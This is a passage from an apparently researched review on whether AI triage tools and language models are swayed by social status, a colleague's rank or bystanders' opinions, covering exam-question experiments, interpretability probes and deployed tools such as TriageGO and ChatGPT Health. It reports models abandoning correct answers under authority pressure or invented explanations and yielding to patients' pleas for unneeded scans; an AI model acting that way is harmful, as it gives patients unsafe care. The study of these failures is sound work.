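A model can avoid contradicting itself within a run and still produce a different order in the next, so the researchers also compared the final rankings from the two runs. Kendall's tau was about 0.90 for all three models, which means the runs ordered about 5% of pairs differently. Pokharel and colleagues emphasise that no model was best on both measures. Their other data, on housing for homeless people, support this more strongly than the triage data, where the models' agreement between runs differed only in the third decimal place.

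The models also sometimes contradicted themselves within a single answer, naming one patient as more urgent but giving reasons to prioritise the other. The researchers used another language model to work out which patient the answer favoured. All three models tested were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

Consistency is not evidence of fairness, though. The researchers point out that their measures cannot detect bias that is perfectly consistent. For example, a model that always put hospital donors first and ranked everyone else by severity could score 1.

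### Wrong answers from senior doctors

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of a colleague's rank by giving three models 308 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, each with five answer choices. Each question's text said that a medical student, a resident (a doctor in training), an attending physician (a fully qualified doctor) or a specialist in the field had chosen a particular answer, and only that person's rank changed between versions.

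| Source of the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Resident | 6.9% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Attending physician | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Specialist | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

*How often each model adopted a colleague's wrong answer (Zhu and colleagues).*

The models mostly did not follow wrong advice. GPT-4o answered correctly 71.4% of the time with no advice and 64.9% of the time when a specialist gave wrong advice, a drop of 6.5 percentage points. Wrong advice from a student lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. Claude's accuracy fell 5.9 points with the specialist's wrong advice and 1.4 points with the student's. These drops are a better measure of the harm than the 16.7% figure, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer without advice.

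Rank also affected how the models responded to correct advice. A specialist's correct answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Claude's by 8.8, while a medical student's correct answer lowered their accuracy by 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively. Giving a student's opinion little weight is reasonable, but these two models seem to have moved away from the answer because a student suggested it.

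Some of the other details that changed the models' answers reflect social standing more than expertise. When GPT-4o disagreed with a physician, it switched to the physician's answer in 6.6% of cases if the physician worked at a leading academic hospital and in 2.8% if the physician worked at a rural one. It followed 10.9% of wrong answers from American physicians and 8.4% of those from Cameroonian physicians. The gaps are small, and a leading hospital may well employ better diagnosticians, but the model had no information about either physician's skill.

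The number of people who disagreed with GPT-4o influenced it more than their rank. In a separate test, GPT-4o answered correctly and was then told that someone preferred a particular wrong answer. It changed its answer in 1.4% of cases when one physician disagreed, 22.0% when three physicians did and 24.1% when a hospital review committee did. When it was also told that current guidelines supported its original answer, none of these rates exceeded 1.3%. GPT-4o never saw the guidelines, so it was relying on one unsupported claim to reject another.

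A similar gradient appears in smaller models. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested eleven open models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding one line about which answer a person of a given rank preferred. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time without the line. Adding that a board-certified physician preferred the correct answer raised accuracy to 92%, and adding that the physician preferred a wrong answer lowered it to 19%. A first-year medical student's preference for a wrong answer barely changed accuracy (52%), but a preference for the correct answer lowered it to 42%.

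A physician's wrong answer also made this model more certain, so its confidence would not have helped anyone notice the mistake. Models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

Oddly, Qwen-2.5-14B became 18 points more accurate when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, presumably because the extra line changed how it handled the question. Its accuracy still fell steadily as the endorser's seniority increased.

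### A look inside the models

Two of the same researchers looked for the point at which a physician's opinion overrides a model's own answer. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on medical questions accompanied by a wrong hint, attributed to one of four people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper reports roughly 60% accuracy without a hint, but also reports using only questions the models had answered correctly.

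A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises the previous layer's numbers. Researchers can estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. In Gemma, the physician's hint made almost no difference until layer 28, where the probability of the correct answer fell sharply, below that of the physician's answer. Hints from more junior people did not cause this reversal.

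Joswin and colleagues also trained simple programs, called probes, on questions without hints to read the correct answer from the model's internal numbers. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% after that layer. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the probes were systematically selecting wrong answers.

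The experiment shows that the hint changes the model's processing well before the final word, and that the change is greater for a physician's hint than for a student's. It does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer. When a model gets a question right, the correct answer is also the one it is about to give, so a probe trained on such questions may have learned to detect only the coming answer. The model could still represent the correct answer in a form the probe cannot detect.

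Asking a model to explain its reasoning did not reliably help. One question concerned a four-day-old boy whose nappies smelled of caramel. Without a hint, Qwen3-8B recognised the smell as a sign of maple syrup urine disease, an inherited disorder, and chose the right treatment. When a physician endorsed the treatment for a different disorder, the model wrongly wrote that the smell was typical of that disorder. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in models built for reasoning. They were more accurate overall, but under pressure from an expert, their reasoning could lead them to the expert's wrong answer.

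A nurse reading such an argument would see no sign of what had changed the advice, as with Gemini's explanations in Wong's headache test.

### Claims in the chart and claims by the user

A medical title made a reported opinion more persuasive, but it did not help a person who claimed the title directly. Zhu and colleagues repeated the same objection to GPT-4o for ten turns. Plain disagreement changed its correct answer at least once in 22.7% of cases, compared with 8.3% when the objector claimed to be the attending or chief physician in the field.

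Joswin and colleagues use this distinction to explain why Wang and colleagues found that stated expertise hardly mattered. Users in that study described their own skill level, often in a subject unrelated to the question. Anyone can claim to be an expert, which is a reason to discount the claim. A sentence that reports a physician's opinion looks more like established fact.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used trivia questions to compare models' deference to sources with their deference to users. Attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. The same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert had less effect in most of them. Neither claim reduced the accuracy of the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three open models, the researchers could suppress most of the deference to sources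 while leaving much of the agreement with users in place. Training a model to resist users' wrong claims may therefore leave its deference to documents unchanged.

A model may resist a request that the head of surgery types into a triage tool, but treat a clerk's note that the head of surgery considers the patient urgent as a finding. Hospital charts contain many such reported opinions. Results from trivia questions may not carry over to triage, but hospitals should test how the model responds to both direct requests and reported opinions.

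Larger models resist pressure better than smaller ones, but they still sometimes give in. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations with false claims about ten health records, under increasing pressure. One message told the model that a named doctor had verified the claim and that it should withdraw its disagreement. Smaller models gave in more often as the pressure grew, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 gave in occasionally.

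### When rank is evidence

A model that gives weight to a specialist's view is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose that a specialist and a model choose different answers to a question, that their errors are independent, and that each is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. If the specialist is right with probability s and the model with probability m, then:

odds that the specialist is right rather than the model = [s / (1 − s)] / [m / (1 − m)]

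GPT-4o answered 71.4% of the exam questions correctly without help, which gives odds of 2.5 to 1 that it is right. A specialist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. When the two disagree, the specialist is 3.6 times as likely to be right, so the model should defer. A student who is right half the time has only even odds, so the model should keep its own answer when they disagree.

By this reasoning, GPT-4o may have deferred too little. When it was wrong and a specialist was right, it switched to the correct answer in only 36.4% of cases. In this example, a model that always sided with the specialist would be right 90% of the time instead of 71%, even though it would copy all of the specialist's errors. The 16.7% in the table comes only from cases where the specialist was wrong, which would be rare with a good specialist. Making models ignore senior doctors would stop them from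 copying those doctors' errors, but it would also prevent many more corrections.

The argument works only if the title indicates relevant knowledge. An orthopaedic surgeon's rank is weak evidence about a rash, and a trustee's is no evidence about any clinical question. Even a relevant specialist may not have seen the patient, or may be offering reassurance, as relatives sometimes do when they play down symptoms.

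A request for priority is a different matter from an opinion about the illness. Suppose a triage tool gives the adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104 a 40% chance of belonging at level 2 and a 60% chance of belonging at level 3. The chief of surgery then calls to ask that the patient go next. The call should change the estimate as follows:

new odds of level 2 = old odds × (chance of such a call if level 2 is right / chance of such a call if level 3 is right)

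If the chief calls about every board member who comes in, the call is equally likely whether the patient is level 2 or level 3, so the estimate stays at 40% despite the chief's seniority. But the chief might also say that the patient's abdomen was rigid an hour ago. If a doctor would report this in 30% of level 2 cases but only 3% of level 3 cases, the odds of level 2 rise tenfold, from 2:3 to 20:3, and its probability becomes 87%. A report from a junior doctor who had felt the same rigid abdomen should have nearly the same effect.

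Some requests are harder to judge. A chief who almost never asks for anything may have noticed something worrying without saying what it was. The sensible response is to ask for the reason and record it, because "the chief asked" gives the next clinician nothing to check.

Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded more to reasons than to rank. When it was wrong, a medical student with a valid explanation corrected it in 58.0% of cases, well above the rate for a specialist who gave no explanation. False explanations also swayed it. Among answers that GPT-4o had initially got right, a clinician's title alone raised the share it abandoned from 1.2% to 3.8%. A plausible but invented explanation raised it to 31.2%, and the two together raised it to 38.7%. GPT-4o had written the invented explanations itself, on request, and could not reliably recognise them as wrong. A senior person who wants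 a friend seen sooner could therefore influence the model more by inventing a symptom than by citing their title.

Models also give in to requests that have no clinical basis. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for unnecessary care. Patients who expressed fear got a CT scan for a headache in 50.5% of cases and opioids for back pain in 22.1%. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ordered the scan by the third round of pleading, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused it through ten rounds. Because the pressure came from patients, these rates may not apply to requests from senior colleagues.

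In the exam-question studies, models chose a diagnosis or treatment, and each question had one correct answer. None of the studies asked models to rate acuity by assigning an ESI level. A model that defers to a specialist on a rare disease might still apply the triage criteria strictly. It might equally be easier to sway on a borderline patient, because neither ESI level is plainly wrong.

A direct test would use many borderline cases, each in five versions. One version would have no phone call. In the other four, either the chief of surgery or a junior doctor would call with the same request, with or without a clinical finding. If the finding changed the ESI level by about the same amount whoever reported it, the tool would be responding to evidence. It would be responding to rank if, without a finding, the chief's request moved patients up and the junior doctor's did not.

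## What triage tools in use have shown

Most experiments on income and rank give their cases directly to a language model. The products hospitals buy also have a fixed set of inputs, a screen and usually a nurse who makes the final decision. Any of these could reduce a status effect or bring it back, so tests of the model alone cannot show what happens to patients.

### How TriageGO works

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how TriageGO worked at three emergency departments in one US health system, which introduced it at different dates between May 2021 and April 2023:

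1. The nurse records the complaint and vital signs as usual. The tool combines these with the patient's age, sex, means of arrival and list of active medical problems.
2. Like the Johns Hopkins version, it estimates the chance of critical care (death or intensive care), emergency surgery and admission to hospital.
3. If the chance of critical care or surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the chance of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5.
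4. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation.
5. The nurse accepts the level or chooses another.

The inputs exclude race, insurance, address and occupation, but two inputs, the means of arrival and the problem list, can still partly reflect social standing.

The adult with moderate abdominal pain and a heart rate of 104 would get the same recommendation whether they were a trustee or a cleaner, if the nurse typed the same complaint and the records were equally complete. An administrator's phone call could affect the triage level only through the nurse, who might describe the pain as worse or reject the recommendation.

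The explanation comes from Shapley values, which divide a model's estimate among its inputs. It is therefore tied to the model's calculation, unlike Gemini's written reasons in the headache test.

### Before and after

The main evaluation of TriageGO, published in *NEJM AI*, covered 174,648 visits to the three departments. It compared the 180 days before each site began using the tool with the 180 days after.

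| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-care patients rated level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| All patients rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All patients rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All patients rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

*Triage levels before and after TriageGO. The second row is what remains after subtracting the two below it from 100%.*

These departments identified more critically ill patients while rating a smaller share of all patients as urgent. This suggests better sorting, since a department can also identify more of them simply by rating more people as urgent. The evaluation found no such improvement for patients who needed emergency surgery.

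The large rise in patients assigned to levels 4 and 5 did not necessarily lengthen their waits. Hospitals often send such patients to a fast-track area, while level 3 patients wait for an ordinary bed. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the tool. Two 180-day periods usually cover different seasons, and these fell during the pandemic, when the mix of patients and the supply of nurses were changing. Training for the new system may also have made nurses more careful, whatever the software recommended. The staggered start dates help somewhat, since a single event is unlikely to have coincided with all three. A stronger design would have included similar hospitals that did not yet have the tool.

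The tool may also have influenced the outcome used to judge its accuracy, since a doctor who sees a level 2 on the screen may be more willing to admit the patient to intensive care. The tool would then seem more accurate partly because staff had acted on its advice.

Nurses also differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, so the results reflect both the tool's judgment and theirs. Nurses' changes can create a gap by social standing even when the tool's recommendations are the same. Suppose the tool recommends level 3 for 100 patients with abdominal pain, half with private insurance and half on Medicaid, and nurses move ten of the privately insured patients and five of the Medicaid patients up to level 2. The privately insured patients are then twice as likely to be seen early. An evaluation that reports only the average rate of agreement, here 85%, would not show this difference.

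### TriageGO's results by race

*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) used records from Yale to study the tool's effect on equity. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, the share of severely ill patients whom triage identified rose by 7.7 percentage points among Black patients and 2.4 points among White patients. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve more caution than the others here.

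The result is plausible because nurses' scores for Black and White patients differed most where nurses had the most discretion, and a tool that applies one formula to everyone gives nurses less reason to rely on first impressions. If Black patients started more than five points behind, the change would have narrowed the gap by about five points.

Better detection of severe illness is only part of fairness, though. Far more patients moved into levels 4 and 5 than were critically ill, and the figures by race do not show whether those lower ratings were equally sound for each group. It is also unclear how the effect varied by insurance. Levin and colleagues had data on how each patient paid, which they used to estimate revenue, so they could compare triage levels for Medicaid and privately insured patients without collecting new data.

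TriageGO also does not choose between patients at the same triage level, where Sangal and colleagues found the wider gaps in queue jumping at Yale.

People with a commercial interest produced much of this evidence. Three of the seven researchers on the equity paper, including Hinson and Levin, list an affiliation with the tool's seller, Beckman Coulter, and two of the three led the data analysis. Yale's ethics board controls access to the patient data, which protects privacy but makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. The 2026 paper, which has several authors employed by Beckman Coulter's parent company or a sister company, estimates the break-even price of such a tool for a hospital. For a crowded department that became 5% more efficient, it was $66.02 a visit if most costs were fixed and $4.69 if costs rose with each patient. None of this makes the triage results wrong, but an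 independent team should repeat them.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. No nurse checks its advice before the patient reads it. Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through its ordinary website for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

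The study used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three doctors decided what the patient should do in each of the 60 cases: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half the cases, called borderline here, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

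Each case then ran under 16 conditions, covering every combination of four details: whether the patient was Black or White, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the text included a friend's or relative's opinion of the symptoms, and whether it included a barrier to care, such as poor insurance, lack of transport or work commitments. This produced 960 answers.

ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%). The answers covered only two illnesses, and the error occurred in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one asthma answer, it identified an early sign of failing breathing but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

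When the researchers later tested the tool on a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it was right all 128 times. Pooling the six emergencies gives an undertriage rate of 17%, though that figure depends just as much on which illnesses the researchers chose. Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* says at one point that the tool undertriaged more than half of all cases, but the rate across all cases with a single right answer was 9%.

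The effects of the four added details were much less clear:

| Detail | Undertriage without it | Undertriage with it | Changed advice without it | Changed advice with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is Black | 14.3% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Patient is a woman | 14.3% | 17.0% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Friend's or relative's opinion | 17.9% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

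*Undertriage in clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, and changes of advice in borderline cases (Ramaswamy and colleagues).*

Only the last comparison, 3.3% against 13.3%, was statistically significant. For race, the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage of Black patients to 14 points more. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that this wide interval reflected sparse events "rather than demonstrated equity". They were less careful in the published paper, which describes the tool as showing resistance to the social biases found in other models.

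When blood results were included, ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient with ketoacidosis in four of eight answers when the patient was described as Black and in one of eight when described as White. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.28 by a Fisher exact test). With so few answers, the test could not show whether the difference reflected a serious bias or chance.

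The test's wording is also a problem because the text stated the patient's race only when the patient was Black, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement. The test therefore compared a Black patient with one of unstated race, and the second description included no neutral word to control for the effect of adding a word to the first.

The result for barriers to care is weak evidence about the effect of income. The category combines insurance, transport and work, which could have different effects, and the interval for undertriage runs from about an eighth of the original odds to nearly double. An effect as large as the one Wong found in Gemini's headache referrals would probably have been visible if it had applied across many cases, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

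### What the odds ratio of 11.7 means

The most quoted result about social influence is that a friend's or relative's opinion raised the odds of changed advice in borderline cases 11.7 times (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The advice changed in 8 of 240 answers without such an opinion and 32 of 240 with one. A direct calculation from those counts gives:

(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers within each case. Many cases never changed, and the effect looks larger once the model accounts for that. Both figures are valid, but the increase of ten percentage points is easier to interpret.

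According to the paper's summary, the effect came from friends and family who played symptoms down, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. That was true of only 21 of the 40 changes, a split that could easily have arisen by chance. Some of the remarks were also false alarms rather than false reassurance, according to the methods section. The results therefore show that a bystander's opinion can change the advice, but they are weak evidence that it usually makes the advice less urgent. The doctors considered 30 of the 32 changed answers acceptable.

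In the study, the remark "it's nothing serious" came from a friend of no particular rank and never from a surgeon, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT Health gives more weight to what people of higher standing say.

An irrelevant clinical detail had a much larger effect than any social one. In one case about suicidal thoughts, a crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 answers, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results.

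### OpenAI's reply and a partial replication

OpenAI told Pulse Today that it welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. The objection about typical use has some merit, because the test told the tool to answer with a single letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first.

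Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much this mattered. They ran the 60 cases, in the version with a White man and no added remarks or barriers, through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer:

| Wording | Answer | Emergencies undertriaged | All cases within the accepted range |
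|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Prose | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 50% | 78.7% |

*Results for six models on the same 60 cases (Fraile Navarro and colleagues).*

The 50% is close to the original study's headline figure, but in the patient-style cases, every answer that was counted as undertriage advised same-day care. These answers often added that the patient should go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. Two language models that converted the written answers into lettered urgency categories scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe.

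This is good evidence that the 52% should not be read as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails people in emergencies. It does not show that the tool is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models. Each format also produced a fresh answer, so they cannot tell how much the advice changed and how much only the scoring did. Results for the asthma case without measurements were also poor in every format. The doctor who reviewed the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice in that case, so part of the dispute is between doctors.

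The replication's main test did not vary race or barriers to care, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original findings about them. In a smaller check with all 16 conditions, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for both the asthma and the ketoacidosis patient every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 7 of 16 answers for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and its advice varied most when the text included someone else's opinion.

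Nobody appears to have published a retest of ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says the team plans to test later versions. OpenAI has since announced a successor, "Health in ChatGPT", which CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes as a dedicated space for medical records. The closest thing to an update is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, in which ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk breathing cases. That is much better than 28 of 32, but the cases and the product were different.

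### Infermedica and an improbable death rate

Randomly assigning patients to a triage method avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after study. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* describes such a study at one busy hospital. Researchers divided 18,000 adults equally among the commercial AI system Infermedica, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester scale. Compared with the Manchester group, the Infermedica group had 61% lower odds of dying in the emergency department (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47) and a lower complication rate (4.4% against 10.3%).

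These effects are surprisingly large for a change in the order of treatment, and the interval for deaths is surprisingly narrow. If the odds ratio is a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, an interval that narrow requires about 520 deaths, or about 6% of the Manchester group and 2.5% of the Infermedica group. The average death rate in the adult studies that Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed was 0.2%. The hospital may have had exceptionally ill patients, or the researchers may have counted deaths or calculated the ratio differently. Until the reason for the discrepancy is clear, the result is poor evidence that Infermedica would save lives elsewhere.

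The researchers say their findings are limited because they studied only one hospital for a short period, and that they could not firmly establish cause. The outcomes they list include waiting times, medical errors and satisfaction, but no comparison between richer and poorer patients. A tool could lower the average death rate and still serve some groups worse than others.

### Other hospitals, general practice and ambulances

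Hospitals are adopting triage software faster than researchers are checking it for unequal effects. Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals* reports that the Massachusetts health system is extending KATE AI, which supports triage nurses, to seven emergency departments. A 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients, and lists equity among the main evidence gaps.

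Researchers who compare patients often group them by medical characteristics. Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026), in *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model*, compared ChatGPT with routine triage on 1,960 past visits to a Turkish hospital. ChatGPT was more likely to rate a case as less urgent than staff did if the patient was older or had diabetes or an injury. The study did not examine income or insurance.

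In general practice, patients often use a symptom checker before they speak to anyone. Cheng (2026), writing for 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which one of these tools reduced patients' uncertainty and helped them choose a suitable level of care. But a tool that helps patients on average might not help those who describe their symptoms less fluently or cannot get the appointment it recommends.

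*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four studies that followed real patients using such tools. All four tools used fixed rules or decision trees. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. A Finnish tool rated 17.2% of patients as less urgent than a nurse did, but its evaluators called 97.6% of its ratings safe because they judged most of the lower ratings harmless.

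None of the four studies compared accuracy between social groups, although three recorded some details about their patients. Alamoudi and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers need to analyze existing data rather than collect more. That seems too optimistic for the most relevant study, an American one that recorded race and insurance. Only 16 of its patients went to an emergency department within two days, and the tool missed two of them. Two missed patients are too few to compare by insurance type, so a useful comparison needs a far larger study.

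Such studies may come too late to influence some decisions. In 2026 the English health service announced that it would offer AI triage nationally through the NHS App, before anyone had published a prospective study of its safety or fairness.

There is even less evidence of this kind for ambulance services. The Canadian study by Slatter and colleagues used its electronic triage scale as the standard for judging paramedics and did not test the scale itself. No one seems to have published an audit of whether dispatch software responds to a caller's income or social standing.

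### VIP flags and staff rank

No published audit appears to have varied a VIP flag, a donor note or the rank of a referring colleague in a triage tool that hospitals or patients were using. None of the 16 conditions in the ChatGPT Health study included any of these cues. The four general practice studies did not record patients' occupations or social connections.

TriageGO does not take a VIP flag as an input, so adding one to the chart would be an uninformative test. A useful experiment would show nurses the same patient and recommended level, with and without a call from an administrator, and compare the levels they chose. If a tool reads free-text notes, the software needs testing too, because a phrase such as "major trustee, please prioritize" could reach the model directly.

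## Changes to the tool that keep severity first

If a phrase like "major trustee" changes a tool's answers, the easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore it. Developers can also retrain the model, withhold the information from it, use fixed rules for part of the decision, or ask separately how urgent the case is and where to send the patient.

### Telling the model to ignore status

Wong repeated the headache test with an added instruction to judge urgency without regard to the patient's job, insurance or address, and to rate it on the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. When the prompt stated the patient's social standing, the gap between the highest and lowest emergency referral rates fell from 37 percentage points to zero in Claude, from 50 to 17 in Gemini, and from 13 to 7 in GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini's gap between poorer and richer ZIP codes fell from 11.4 points to 5.8. It narrowed in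 five of the six pairs of areas but widened in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The gap in one pair may have widened by chance, because a gap based on 150 runs per ZIP code can move by several points. The overall improvement is uncertain for the same reason. If Wong ran the second test as often as the first, the fall of 5.6 points has a margin of error of about six points, so the instruction might have done almost nothing or removed the whole gap. The change in GPT-5.4-mini amounts to two runs out of 30.

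The instruction also asked the model both to consider the worst plausible cause and to disregard insurance. The first request alone may have closed Claude's gap by leading it to send everyone with this headache to hospital, even if insurance still influenced its judgment. Sending everyone is right for this headache, but the same instruction could fill a department with patients who have mild stomach aches. Testing each request separately would show which one worked.

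In Aljohani and colleagues' audit of children's cases, every prompt already listed insurance, neighbourhood, housing, language and race as invalid grounds for a triage level. GPT-OSS-120B still changed two-fifths of its levels when the researchers added a line of context. They did not test prompts without the list, so the list may have helped somewhat, but it was clearly not enough.

Young and Matthews compared prompts with and without a fairness instruction, though for the patient's sex, not wealth. They also asked the models to reason step by step through the complaint, the vital signs and the expected resources.

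| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.9% |

*Share of paired cases in which the triage level changed with the patient's sex and name (Young and Matthews).*

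The fairness instruction made GPT-4.1-Nano change its urgency levels almost four times as often. Gemini changed levels as often as before, but more evenly. The female version got the less urgent level 1.10 times as often as the male version, down from 1.34 times. The ratio barely changed for DeepSeek, which had the strongest bias against women (2.15 before and 2.12 after).

Step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's agreement with the nurses. Gemini's flip rate looks steady only because the model rated 93% of patients level 1, meaning they needed immediate rescue, which left little room for its ratings to differ between men and women.

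An instruction takes little effort to add, so it is worth trying. But the same sentence helped one model and made another less stable, so a developer should keep it only if it improves results with the model and prompt the hospital will use.

### Training on triage cases

Further training had a larger effect. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, describe how they made the steadier version of Qwen2.5-7B. They had the original model condense each of 117,247 visit records from a children's hospital into a short case description. They then trained the model to give the triage level the nurse had assigned, and added 245 expert-written cases in the style of the ESI handbook. On 353 other visits to the same hospital, disagreement with the nurses fell from 51.7% to 25.9%.

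In the later audit, Aljohani and colleagues found that adding a line of context changed 16.02% of triage levels before training and 5.27% after. Taking each pair of descriptions together, as before, training cut the gap between stable and unstable housing from 31 points to about 4, but cut the gap between commercial insurance and no insurance only from 8 points to about 5.

One effect was worse in the trained model. When the added line said that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, which does not change how ill the child is, the original model gave a less urgent level in 7.1% of cases and the trained model in 10.5%.

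Training may have worked because the case descriptions drew on the complaint, vital signs, examination and medical history. The records had no separate fields for insurance or address, so the model got extensive practice choosing a level from clinical facts.

But nurses assigned the levels, so the model can still copy unequal scoring through details such as a child's earlier visits to the department. Adding a line about insurance to a case would not reveal this, because the visit history is the same with or without that line.

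Full agreement with nurses isn't the right goal either. Emergency physicians reviewed 100 of the training study's test cases and agreed with the nurse's level in 74. The trained model disagreed with the nurses about as often as the physicians did, but nobody has yet shown whether they disagreed in the same cases. The researchers say that overtriage at level 3 routinely exceeds 25% at this hospital, and they plan a new test based on patient outcomes.

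Cleaner labels are scarce. When the researchers trained the model on the handbook-style cases alone, overtriage rose from 31.0% to 36.7%. A hospital could instead ask experienced nurses to re-score a few thousand past visits without seeing the patient's name, insurance, address or original triage level. This would remove the most obvious influences on the labels, but not those in the wording of the notes, and it would take a lot of nurses' time.

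### Keeping status out of the acuity step

None of the four ESI decision points uses a patient's insurance, employer, address, donations or VIP flag, so a developer can withhold these fields from the acuity step to keep the model from responding to them.

Many proxies would remain. Zhang's list includes arrival by ambulance, missed appointments, frequent earlier visits and previous discharge to a nursing facility, and some of these also contain information about a patient's health. The two kinds of information are hard to separate. Zhang told ChatGPT to leave anything relevant to the ESI level out of the descriptions, but it sometimes included such details, and Zhang had to remove them by hand.

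A program that removes signs of social status from free-text notes could also delete a clinical fact. The condensed records in the training study give some idea of the risk. A paediatric emergency physician compared 50 of them with the original notes and judged 90% to be faithful. Most of the others had left something out, and none contained invented findings. The physician was checking clinical accuracy, so we can't infer from the result whether condensing a note would also remove a phrase like "major trustee".

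Withholding too much patient information can make the tool worse. When Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, sex and age, Gemini's flips almost disappeared, and its agreement with nurses barely fell (weighted kappa from 0.60 to 0.58). But DeepSeek's agreement fell from 0.54 to 0.45 and Nemotron's from 0.44 to 0.21. Age and sex are often clinically important. If the tool isn't told that a 28-year-old with abdominal pain is a woman, it has less reason to flag a possible ectopic pregnancy.

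Language and housing need more care than insurance, since they sometimes bear on how much danger a patient is in. A reasonable approach is to pass on the clinical consequence instead of the social label:

| What staff learn | What the acuity step receives | What the disposition step receives |
|---|---|---|
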